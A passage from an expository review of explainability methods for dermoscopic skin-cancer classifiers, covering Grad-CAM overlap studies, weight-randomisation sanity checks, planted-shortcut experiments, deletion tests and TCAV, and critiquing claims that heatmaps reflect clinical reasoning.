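The study also included only melanomas that the classifier had diagnosed correctly, so it cannot show whether agreement would have been lower for naevi or for lesions the classifier misdiagnosed. If agreement had been the same for those lesions, it could not have explained why the classifier chose melanoma.

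The dermatologists also ranked the methods by preference, this time with the names visible. Both put Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in the top two and LIME and Eigen-CAM in the bottom two, although LIME had come second in overall agreement. One praised Grad-CAM for outlining the lesion most accurately. The other wrote that LIME's maps don't explain why areas of skin that look clinically similar have different patterns. These comments are useful for designing a display, but they concern plausibility. The paper concludes that there is "significant agreement" between clinical features and heatmaps, but its discussion says the experiment could not concretely measure whether the methods focused on the same features as the experts.

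### Overlap with individual structures

A more direct test is to have experts outline the structures and measure how much of the heat lies on them. Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021), in *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, did this with data from the 2018 ISIC challenge. The set has 2,386 images of melanomas and naevi, outlined for globules, streaks, pigment network, negative network (pale lines around darker patches) and milia-like cysts (small whitish dots). Of these images, 1,963 contain at least one of the five structures.

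Nunnari and colleagues trained two networks to diagnose eight kinds of lesion and drew a Grad-CAM map for the class that each network predicted. VGG16 produced maps of 24 by 24 cells. ResNet50 classified slightly better, but its maps had only 8 by 8 cells. To compare a map with an outline, they kept only the map's cells above a threshold and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. They tried eleven thresholds for each structure and reported the best result, so the averages below are, if anything, slightly high.

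| Structure | Images | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 1,502 | 0.141 | 0.133 |
| Globules | 601 | 0.067 | 0.079 |
| Milia-like cysts | 574 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| Negative network | 188 | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| Streaks | 98 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| Any of the five | 1,963 | 0.132 | 0.136 |

If the hot region and the structure are the same size, an index of 0.141 means they share about a quarter of their area. The best entry in the challenge, a network trained specifically to outline these structures, scored 0.307, or a little under half. Experts often disagree about where a structure lies, so it is unsurprising that even this network was far from a perfect match. Nunnari and colleagues see the heatmaps as a possible substitute where nobody has outlined the structures, because they reach almost half of the dedicated network's score without any training on outlines.

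It is harder to tell whether the heatmaps contain any information about the structures. A region covering the entire lesion would also overlap with every structure inside it, and its Jaccard index for each structure would equal the share of the lesion that the structure occupies. If a pigment network fills 14% of a lesion, for example, marking the whole lesion would score 0.14. The experiments don't compare the heatmaps with this baseline. For one melanoma, Nunnari and colleagues report that marking the whole photograph scores 0.064, compared with 0.243 for the best VGG16 map. The map's higher score could have come just from separating the lesion from the skin.

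The low scores don't prove that the networks ignore these structures either. One cell of the ResNet50 map covers 1.6% of the photograph. If a milia-like cyst covers 0.2% and the map highlights exactly the right cell, the Jaccard index is only 0.13. But resolution can't be the whole reason for the low scores, because Nunnari and colleagues expected the finer VGG16 maps to match the structures better, and they didn't. The networks may rely on something else, or Grad-CAM may fail to show what they rely on. We can't tell which from the overlap, because it would be the same in both cases.

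Nunnari and colleagues also tested whether the overlap was lower when the diagnosis was wrong, which could help doctors spot mistakes. With VGG16, the average index was 0.135 for the 279 melanomas it classified correctly and 0.086 for the 158 it got wrong. The difference is statistically significant but only about half a standard deviation, so many misclassified melanomas had more overlap than many correct ones. For naevi the difference went the other way, with 0.134 for correct diagnoses and 0.143 for wrong ones. With ResNet50, misclassified melanomas had slightly more overlap than correct ones (0.132 against 0.114). Nunnari and colleagues found no significant difference there, but the test needs to be redone because its printed statistic, 49,693.5, is higher than the maximum possible when 437 melanomas are divided into two groups. Low overlap would therefore give doctors some warning of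 VGG16's mistakes on melanomas, but none of its mistakes on naevi.

Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues used outlines from the same challenge but compared them with heatmaps by eye. They trained an Inception-v4 network to separate melanomas from benign lesions and drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, LIME and SHAP for four example images, two classified correctly and two incorrectly. Most of the methods highlighted things the photographer had introduced, such as coloured patches, gel bubbles and ruler marks. When heatmaps did highlight the lesion, the researchers found this insufficient as an explanation because it amounted to saying that the network predicted melanoma "because there is a skin lesion".

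The four methods also gave different maps for the same confident and correct predictions. Some difference is expected, since each method defines importance in its own way, but it means that an overlap score depends on both the classifier and the heatmap method. A researcher who reports only the method with the best overlap has chosen the maps that look most plausible, which may not be the ones that most faithfully reflect how the classifier works.

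Even if the highlighted area matched the right structure, the heatmap would not name that structure. Some systems add the name in words. *AI-Driven Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2024) describes one such system, by Chanda and colleagues, that provides text as well as marked regions with each diagnosis.

### Overlap with the whole lesion

More recent studies have compared heatmaps with outlines of whole lesions, which are easier to obtain than expert outlines of individual structures, and have reported much higher scores. Cherukuri and Vara Prasad (2025) combined four networks in *EnsembleSkinNet* and reported 98.3% accuracy on HAM10000. They define "explainability accuracy" as the share of images in which the area Grad-CAM highlights and a dermatologist's outline of the lesion have a Jaccard index (intersection over union) of at least 0.7. They report 93.6% and interpret this as a sign that the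 model's visual reasoning matches what an expert would expect. Their results table gives 96.5% for a measure with the same name, and they don't explain the difference.

A plain disc, drawn without a classifier, can pass this test. If a round lesion has a radius of 60 pixels and a disc with a radius of 70 pixels is centred on it, the shared area is the lesion and the combined area is the disc, so the Jaccard index is 60² / 70², or 0.73. Any centred disc with a radius between 51 and 71 pixels scores at least 0.7 for this lesion. Photographers normally put the lesion in the middle of the frame, so a disc of average size at the centre of every photograph could pass the test for many round lesions.

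The criterion also fails heatmaps that a dermatologist would find much more informative. Suppose a melanoma has a blue-whitish veil over a fifth of its area, the classifier relies on the veil, and the heatmap matches the veil exactly. The heatmap's Jaccard index with the lesion is then only 0.2, so it fails, whereas a disc covering the whole lesion and a rim of healthy skin passes. A classifier that used local dermoscopic structures could therefore have a lower explainability accuracy than one that responded to the lesion as a dark blob.

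Cherukuri and Vara Prasad describe the criterion in two ways that are not equivalent. They write that the heat should overlap with the lesion by at least 70%, and they give the Jaccard threshold of 0.7 in brackets. Heat that covers a quarter of the lesion and nothing else lies entirely inside it but has a Jaccard index of 0.25. If the criterion requires only that 70% of the heat lie inside the lesion, the map of the veil would pass, but so would a map of any other spot on the lesion.

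Neither version helps explain why a network chooses one diagnosis over another. Melanomas and naevi both have an outline, so a network could highlight the whole lesion every time and still confuse the two. If the heatmap is faithful, high overlap is evidence that the network isn't relying on some shortcuts, such as a ruler at the edge of the frame. Cherukuri and Vara Prasad claim more than this when they describe heat on the lesion as heat on "diagnostically relevant areas".

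Heat outside the lesion isn't always a fault, either. *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Based Approach* (Jaworek-Korjakowska, Brodzicki and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Le and colleagues on a classifier for the seven lesion types in HAM10000. The classifier performed worse as Le and colleagues removed more of the surrounding skin. Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues suggest that the texture of this skin contributes to accuracy and may help to identify the part of the body. This has some clinical basis, since the signs of early melanoma on the face differ from those on the palms and soles. Alternatively, the removed areas may have contained shortcuts. In either case, a faithful heatmap would show heat on the surrounding skin, and a test based on the lesion's outline would mark it as wrong.

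Ilyosbekov (2025), in *MelanomaNet*, scored the border separately from the rest of the lesion. His classifier, trained on 17,731 images from the 2019 ISIC challenge, comes with Grad-CAM++ heatmaps and two alignment scores. Each score is the average heat inside a mask:

alignment = Σ M(i,j) · H(i,j) / Σ M(i,j)

H is the heat at a pixel, from 0 to 1, and M is 1 inside the mask and 0 elsewhere. One mask covers the lesion and the other a band along its edge. The mean scores on test images were 0.60 for the lesion and 0.53 for the border. Ilyosbekov takes the lesion score as evidence that the network focuses mainly on the lesion rather than the background, and considers the border score consistent with border features contributing to the classification.

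But the formula ignores heat outside the mask. A map with a heat of about 0.6 across the whole photograph would score 0.60 for both the lesion and the background. Supporting the claim about focus would require comparing the lesion's score with the average heat outside it. The border score has a further problem because the band along the edge includes both lesion and skin, and some heat from a hot lesion will spread into it, especially in a coarse map. A border score of 0.53 and a lesion score of 0.60 show only that the edge was, on average, slightly cooler than the lesion as a whole, not that the border's irregularity played any part.

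MelanomaNet's own output, however, includes an example in which an irregular border may have counted slightly against a melanoma diagnosis. The system classified the lesion as melanoma with 100% confidence, but its concept score for an irregular border, calculated with a fast variant of TCAV, was −0.33. This is only one example, and the concept scores need testing too, but it illustrates why average border heat is poor evidence of whether the border counted for or against a diagnosis.

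The masks add their own errors. An algorithm, not a dermatologist, drew them by separating dark pixels from light ones at a brightness threshold and cleaning up the result. Ilyosbekov notes that this method can fail when a lesion has low contrast. He also acknowledges that the explanations cannot guarantee that the network's internal reasoning follows clinical logic.

### A dermatologist's review of eleven cases

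Çetinel, Gül and Öztaş Kara (2026) are more cautious in *DVM-SLC* about what their heatmaps establish. Their classifier takes an ordinary clinical photograph and a dermoscopic image of the same lesion, along with details such as the patient's age, and chooses between 11 diagnoses. It processes the two images in separate branches, each with its own Grad-CAM map. Öztaş Kara, a dermatologist with 15 years of experience, reviewed one representative case per diagnosis. She checked whether the heat covered the lesion and corresponded to meaningful features such as vessels, a changed pigment network or blue-white structures.

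Many of the maps were incomplete. In the melanoma, the clinical photograph's map missed the protruding parts of the lesion, and the dermoscopic map covered only a limited portion. In a basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads), the clinical map missed almost the entire lesion. The dermoscopic maps were generally more compact and closer to the lesion's structures. In a dermatofibroma (a benign nodule) and an inflammatory lesion, the maps left out large areas, but some of the dermoscopic heat fell on recognisable signs such as scar-like pale patches and ring-like arrangements.

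Çetinel and colleagues state that the review is not quantitative evidence of localisation. A single reviewer, who was also an author, examined one case per diagnosis and had no expert outlines to measure the heatmaps against. They conclude only that a heatmap can look reasonable and still miss diagnostically important parts of a lesion.

A heatmap with incomplete coverage may still accurately show what the classifier used. If the classifier recognised the melanoma from one small structure, a faithful map would highlight only that structure. A map that covered every protrusion would look better to a dermatologist but would misrepresent how the classifier reached its answer.

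Öztaş Kara made one of her more favourable comments about a case from the category of other benign lesions. She judged the clinical map weak or incorrect but found the focus of the dermoscopic map more meaningful. Yet the classifier scored zero for this category on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, meaning it correctly identified none of these lesions in testing.

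## Do heatmaps depend on what the classifier has learned?

A heatmap can cover a lesion, or even the blue-whitish veil inside it, without depending on anything the classifier learned in training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimum test for any explanation method. They replaced the network's weights, which store what it has learned, with random numbers and compared the new heatmap with the original. If the two maps are alike, the method can't explain what the network learned, because the randomized network has learned nothing.

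### Randomising the weights

In the cascading version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layer nearest the output, redrew the map, then randomised the next layer as well, and so on down to the first. They also randomised single layers and left the others intact, since a map may depend on some layers and not on others. Eigen-CAM, for example, does not use the logit, so randomising only the last layer would not change its maps. Their largest network was Inception v3, which recognises objects in everyday photographs. They compared maps by rank correlation, which measures how far two maps rank pixels in a similar order of importance. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

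Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. This method computes a gradient for every pixel but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues used to bring out the tiger cat's stripes, also failed because its fine detail comes from a Guided Backprop map.

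Integrated gradients had a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when the scores kept their signs, but it stayed high for absolute values. The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black, the skin has a brightness of 200 and the lesion has a brightness of 50. With random gradients of similar size everywhere, the skin's scores are still about four times as large as the lesion's, so the lesion's outline appears in the map. Margeloiu and colleagues displayed absolute values in their dermoscopic maps, which removes the signs, the part of the map most sensitive to the weights in this test.

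Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the training labels. A network can memorise shuffled labels, and theirs reached over 95% accuracy on the training images, but it can only guess on new ones. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The integrated gradients maps of a handwritten digit still showed the digit, and someone who looked only at the maps could have taken them for a legitimate explanation. The same comparison is possible in dermoscopy. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, but they used them to check concept-based explanations, not heatmaps.

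### Why a map of edges looks like clinical reasoning

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp transitions in an image and needs no training. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. A single row of pixels is enough to illustrate how it arises.

Let the row cross from skin with a brightness of 200 to a lesion with a brightness of 50. At each pixel, an untrained filter takes three times the pixel's value and subtracts its two neighbours. The network sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. In the skin the filter gives 600 − 400 = 200, and inside the lesion 150 − 100 = 50. At the first lesion pixel it gives 150 − 200 − 50 = −100, which becomes zero. This one inactive position alters the gradients around it:

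| | Skin | Skin | Last skin pixel | First lesion pixel | Second lesion pixel | Lesion | Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When the map shows absolute values, it is flat except for a bright line along the lesion's border, even though the network has not been trained on lesions.

An edge-like heatmap of a bird photograph only outlines the bird. In dermoscopy, the border is a diagnostic criterion, and streaks, globules and the lines of a pigment network also have edges. Because the map follows irregularities in the border, a dermatologist who compares the maps of a jagged melanoma and a smooth naevus might conclude that the network has learned to assess borders. Young and colleagues call edge-like maps "particularly dangerous" in skin cancer detection for this reason.

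*Image-Driven Multimodal Deep Learning for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that its Grad-CAM maps emphasise lesion edges and abnormal pigmentation, which it describes as clinically relevant. *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* introduces a Grad-CAM map by pointing out the irregular edges and uneven pigmentation in the photograph. Grad-CAM maps did change with the classifier's weights in the 2018 test, unlike the output of an edge detector, but they still mark only a location, not a property such as irregularity.

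### How firm are the verdicts?

Grad-CAM's maps visibly changed when the network was randomised, but a researcher who used only SSIM might have concluded that the method failed the test. By that measure, its maps from the randomised Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often have large empty areas, which probably raises their SSIM whatever the network has learned.

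A trained network's heatmap can also resemble a random network's even when it is correct. As Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge, a convolutional network with random weights still responds to contrasts in the image. If a trained classifier relies on the lesion's border, a faithful map shows a bright ring, and the random network's map might show one too. The test is therefore more convincing over many images and networks than on one example, and most convincing when randomizing the weights doesn't change the map at all.

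### Thirty melanoma classifiers

Young and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because it had passed the 2018 checks, which they repeated on dermoscopic images. They also tested Kernel SHAP, which the 2018 experiments had not covered. They took 5,403 naevi and 614 melanomas from HAM10000 and set aside 200 of each for testing. They then trained 30 Inception-type networks on balanced samples of the remaining images, with different training settings. The mean AUC, which is the probability that a network scores a random melanoma above a random naevus, was 85%. Seventeen test images were each misclassified by at least 25 of the 30 networks, and three primary care physicians classified only four, five and six of these correctly.

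| Check | Grad-CAM | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility: mean SSIM of two runs on the same network and image | 1 | 0.92 |
| Weight dependence: loss of SSIM across successive randomised layers | 23%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 4% | 17%, 3%, 5%, 3%, 7% |
| Sensitivity: average difference in SSIM between three networks with an AUC of 85% | 20% | 20% |

Grad-CAM easily passed the reproducibility check because it involves no randomness. Kernel SHAP samples random sets of regions, so its maps vary slightly between runs. This variation could account for almost half of the 17% loss in the next row.

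Young and colleagues conclude that both methods depend on the weights. The maps changed, but if the drops in similarity at each step are additive, a Grad-CAM map still has an SSIM of about 0.64 with the original after all five steps. Much of the map's structure seems to remain after those layers lose what they had learned.

The third check is harder to interpret. Swapping one classifier for another with the same AUC changed the Grad-CAM map by 20%, nearly as much as the first step of randomisation did. The three networks may have used different features, or the maps may vary for reasons that have little to do with the diagnosis. Young and colleagues favour the first explanation. They conclude that networks with the same AUC can rely on completely different rationales, and their main example is the network whose maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. But nobody knew which features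 the three networks used, so there was no way to tell how much their maps should have differed. Young and colleagues also did not fill in the dark corners to see whether the diagnosis changed.

Experiments by Margeloiu and colleagues provide further evidence that heatmaps of skin lesions respond to training. They trained the same ResNet-18 design twice on 2,400 images, once normally and once adversarially, and the second network's gradient maps were sharper and more concentrated on the lesion. The maps also depended heavily on the strength of the misleading changes in the training images. But the researchers judged the maps by eye, because they thought tests based on altered images made less sense for adversarially trained networks. The sharper maps may reflect a change in the classifier without explaining it any better.

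### Passing is not enough

Young and colleagues' checks can rule out a method whose maps ignore the network, since such maps can't be faithful, but passing the checks doesn't show that a map highlights the right place. A method that computed a perfectly faithful heatmap and then flipped it left to right would pass them all while marking the wrong side of the lesion. Its maps would be the same on every run, change when the weights did, and differ between classifiers that use different features.

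*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them using numbers called attention weights. After the network's weights were randomised, the new heatmaps had little correlation with the old ones. The paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but it overlooked that a flipped map would also have had a low correlation.

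### Planting a shortcut

Testing whether a heatmap highlights the right place requires a network already known to rely on a particular feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such networks by adding shortcuts such as a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images. They used radiographs of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Each shortcut appeared in only one class. For instance, every hand radiograph of a child before puberty carried the tag. They then added the shortcut to images from other classes. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if its prediction switched to the shortcut's class for more than 85% of those images, and as normal if it switched for fewer than 10%.

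For a network that relies on the tag, the ideal heatmap marks only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured the SSIM between this ideal and the actual maps. They also measured it for normal networks given images with a tag, where any resemblance is a false alarm. In each cell below, the first number is for the network that relied on the tag and the second is for the one that didn't.

| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breed |
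|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. The dog-breed result weakens the encouraging first numbers, because the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely for the network that ignored the tag. The tag's sharp, high-contrast edges may be enough to make a heatmap highlight it, and rulers and ink marks in dermoscopic photographs have such edges too.

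Guided Backprop failed the randomisation test in 2018, but here it marked the known tag best, and its gap between the two networks was the largest or nearly the largest in every task. It also had the highest false alarm scores in every task. Its maps for the two networks were the most alike, with an SSIM of about 0.7, which fits its earlier failure. So a method can respond weakly to the weights and still mark a conspicuous shortcut, but anyone using it would need a normal network for comparison.

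The researchers had trouble detecting the blurred background with all four heatmap methods, even when they knew what to look for. Differences in focus or colour between clinics might be similarly hard to find in dermoscopic heatmaps. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM, the usual choice in dermoscopy.

### Suspected and unknown shortcuts

Checking for a suspected shortcut is easier than discovering an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues advise researchers who suspect a shortcut to choose images that contain it and draw the heatmap for the class it accompanies. To check whether a classifier uses ink as a shortcut for melanoma, a hospital would draw melanoma heatmaps for photographs that contain ink. Because heatmaps can give false alarms, heat on the ink would only be a reason to erase it and measure the change in the logit.

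Someone who doesn't suspect that a classifier relies on ink may be looking at photographs without any, where no heatmap can mark it. Adebayo and colleagues imitated this situation by comparing the maps of the two kinds of network on images without the tag. For three of the methods, the SSIM was between 0.32 and 0.42, which they describe as weak similarity. The maps differed, but nothing in them pointed to a tag. Outside an experiment, there is also no normal network to compare with, and Young and colleagues found that separately trained classifiers have different maps anyway.

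Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, and the researchers told some of them about possible shortcuts. For networks that relied on a shortcut, participants without an explanation gave a median rating of 4. Participants with SmoothGrad heatmaps gave 3, whether or not they knew about the shortcuts. The median fell to 2, a rejection, only among participants who knew about the shortcuts and saw TCAV scores. TCAV tests a concept by name, so these participants could look up the score for the shortcut. They rated the normal network only one point higher, at 3. Dermatologists who know what rulers and ink look like might do better with heatmaps than these participants did.

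*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on that task. The dark corners that Young and colleagues noticed give this view some support, since the corners were visible in the photographs and obviously irrelevant.

### Removing what the heatmap marks

Deletion and insertion tests work on any classifier, unlike tests with planted shortcuts, which require a specially trained network. In a deletion test, researchers remove parts of the image one at a time, starting with the hottest on the heatmap, and record the probability of the diagnosis after each removal. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability falls quickly, so the area under the probability curve is small. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the hottest parts first, so a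 faithful heatmap makes the probability rise quickly and the area is large.

Removing part of an image means putting something else there, such as a black square. A classifier trained on skin images has not been trained on lesions with black squares in them. Its output may change because the squares add dark areas and sharp edges, rather than because they hide part of the image. If so, the drop in probability is weak evidence about the heatmap.

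In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much this matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed patches by making them black, white or equal to the darkest value in the scan, or by attention masking, which excludes a patch from the network's calculations so that nothing has to replace it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

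| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. With black patches, none of the three was clearly better than removing patches at random, because black patches reduced the network's confidence so quickly that their order hardly mattered. With attention masking, all three were much better than random. Grad-CAM could therefore seem almost useless or clearly informative on the same scans, depending on the mask. The network was correct on only 57% of the test scans, so the figures may differ for a stronger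 classifier. Attention masking also can't be used on convolutional networks, which have no attention to mask.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, instead replaces removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. It removes up to 20% of the breast's pixels, once starting with the hottest and once with the coldest, and calculates how much further the score falls when the hottest go first. An uninformative map gets zero. Applying this to dermoscopy would take some care, because smoothing over a pigment network leaves a patch without structure, which can itself be a sign of melanoma.

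### Recent tests on skin lesions

Some dermoscopy studies now report tests of this kind. *Image-Driven Multimodal Deep Learning for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a deletion score of 0.49 for its Grad-CAM maps. This score is the average drop in the probability of the correct diagnosis as the researchers remove the hottest pixels. They also report a score of 0.58 for altering the coldest pixels. By the published formula, this second score is the probability that remains, and the researchers interpret it as a minimal effect.

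Whether altering the coldest pixels had a minimal effect depends on the starting probability. If that averaged 0.95, altering the coldest pixels lowered it by 0.37 and altering the hottest lowered it by 0.49, a difference of only 0.12. With a starting probability of 0.8, the difference would be 0.27. However, the study's text describes the second score, for the coldest pixels, as the change in confidence. If that is correct, altering the coldest pixels had the larger effect. The two scores therefore only weakly support the study's conclusion that the network relies on diagnostically relevant features.

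*Edge- and Color–Texture-Aware Bag-of-Local-Features Model for Accurate and Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* masks images from the 2018 ISIC challenge according to its heatmaps and measures the change in accuracy. Accuracy is less sensitive than the logit because it changes only when a diagnosis switches between right and wrong.

Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, tested the heatmaps' location, not their faithfulness, but they included a control that most such studies lack. On 300 images from HAM10000, they compared the heatmaps' overlap with the lesion to that of a fixed disc in the centre of the frame. The disc had a Jaccard index of 0.47, compared with 0.35 for Grad-CAM++, 0.34 for Score-CAM and 0.25 for Grad-CAM. The disc had some advantage because they set its size from the average lesion.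 Even so, they withdrew a claim from their submitted manuscript that the network bases its predictions on the lesion. The low overlap doesn't prove that claim false, since a faithful map may cover only a small part of the lesion.

Other studies still judge heatmaps by eye. *Explainable ensemble deep learning with semantic searching for skin disease classification* relies on visual inspection because its images have no lesion outlines. It takes high confidence as a sign that the network uses relevant features, but a network that had learned to detect ink would also be confident. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) shows a correctly classified melanoma with almost all of the Grad-CAM heat outside the lesion. The network may have used the background, or the map may be wrong. Removing the highlighted background and measuring the change in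 the logit would help distinguish these explanations.

Judging heatmaps by eye is riskier with vision transformers. *SkinGenBench* (2025) compared Grad-CAM maps from two classifiers of dermoscopic images. The ResNet-50's maps were compact and followed the lesion's boundary, while the vision transformer's maps spread beyond it. The paper calls the compact maps "diagnostically coherent". But in the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, Grad-CAM produced a more diffuse map than the other class-specific methods, yet over the whole test set it had the best insertion score and tied for the best deletion score under attention masking.

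## How does TCAV test for dermatological concepts, and what has it found?

A heatmap marks a location in the image, and the viewer has to name the feature there. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The researcher first names a concept and defines it with example images. The concept need not occupy one place in the image, so TCAV can test for asymmetry or the number of colours as well as for a blue-whitish veil.

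### From example images to a direction

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a melanoma classifier is sensitive to the blue-whitish veil. She first chooses a layer of the network. For an image x, that layer outputs a list of numbers f(x), called activations. (A convolutional layer produces a grid for each feature map, and Kim and colleagues join the grids into one list.) She then collects images with and without the veil, runs them through the network and records each image's activations at that layer.

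Next she trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The CAV is the unit vector v that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the veil images. Adding a little of v to a lesion's activations moves them towards the veil side. The concept dataset can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine to show that a network associated dumbbells with arms.

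If the linear classifier can distinguish new images with a veil from new images without one, the layer contains information about the veil, but the network may not use that information. For example, a network that diagnoses melanoma from ink marks might well encode the veil just because some of its filters respond to blue. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat these as separate questions. The linear classifier's accuracy shows whether the network encodes a concept, and the TCAV score is meant to show whether the prediction uses it.

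The linear classifier's accuracy has to be measured on images it has not seen. If a layer has more activations than the concept dataset has images, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training images, however they are labelled. Random labels therefore produce a CAV too, and Kim and colleagues warn that a test based on such a CAV is unlikely to mean anything.

The images without the concept also affect what the CAV represents. Kim and colleagues usually used random photographs for these, but they also describe relative CAVs, which separate two related concepts. In dermoscopy, a CAV that separates atypical from typical pigment networks would be a fairly direct test of irregularity, whereas one that separates atypical networks from lesions without a network might mainly represent the presence of lines.

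### From a direction to a score

Let h be the part of the network above the chosen layer, which turns activations into the melanoma logit. The sensitivity of that logit to the concept, for one image, is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The directional derivative is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations begin to move along the CAV. Suppose a layer has only two activations and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). If the logit's gradient for one melanoma is (0.5, −0.2), the derivative is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so moving toward the concept raises the logit. If the gradient for another melanoma is (0.1, −0.4), the derivative is 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.16, so moving toward the concept lowers the logit.

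The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images with a positive derivative:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

With just those two melanomas, the score would be 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) give the usual reading in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*: a score near 1 means that the concept shifts predictions towards the class, a score near 0 means that it shifts them away, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

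To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. A concept can pass this test without being important, because with enough runs even a small difference from 0.5 is statistically significant. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean of 0.53 passes over 500 runs, where it is more than three standard errors from 0.5, but fails over 20.

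Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept they could estimate independently. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, using a different share of wrong captions for each network. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions. Higher accuracy suggested more reliance on the picture and less on the caption. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this estimate. When 50 people looked at heatmaps from two of the networks, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. This test favoured TCAV, though, because a printed word and a cucumber have much less in common than streaks and a pigment network.

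The medical example in the original TCAV paper was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For the most severe grade, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For the mildest grade, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade. A doctor would find that implausible, but the network tended to rate mild cases as moderate, so the score may have correctly reflected a fault in the network.

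### Signs without sizes

TCAV counts how many derivatives are positive and ignores their sizes. Suppose four melanomas have derivatives of 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and −5 for the blue-whitish veil. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75, which suggests that the veil favours melanoma. But the mean derivative is about −1.2, because the veil lowers the melanoma logit considerably for the fourth lesion and barely raises it for the others.

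A score of 1 is therefore evidence of a consistent effect, but not necessarily a strong one. The ink-detecting network could get a score of 1 for the veil if moving towards the veil raised every melanoma's logit slightly, even if ink raised it a thousand times as much. Testing the seven checklist criteria wouldn't reveal ink's larger effect, because TCAV only gives results for the concepts tested.

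Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take the size of the derivatives into account. Schnoor and colleagues propose one that replaces each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the derivative is zero. α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 1, the four votes in the example become 0.508, 0.504, 0.512 and almost 0, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.38. Their recommended version first divides each derivative by its uncertainty, so that each vote becomes the probability that the true derivative is positive. This makes the score more reliable, but it still doesn't measure how much of a diagnosis depends on the concept, because derivatives of −5 and −500 each count as a single vote against.

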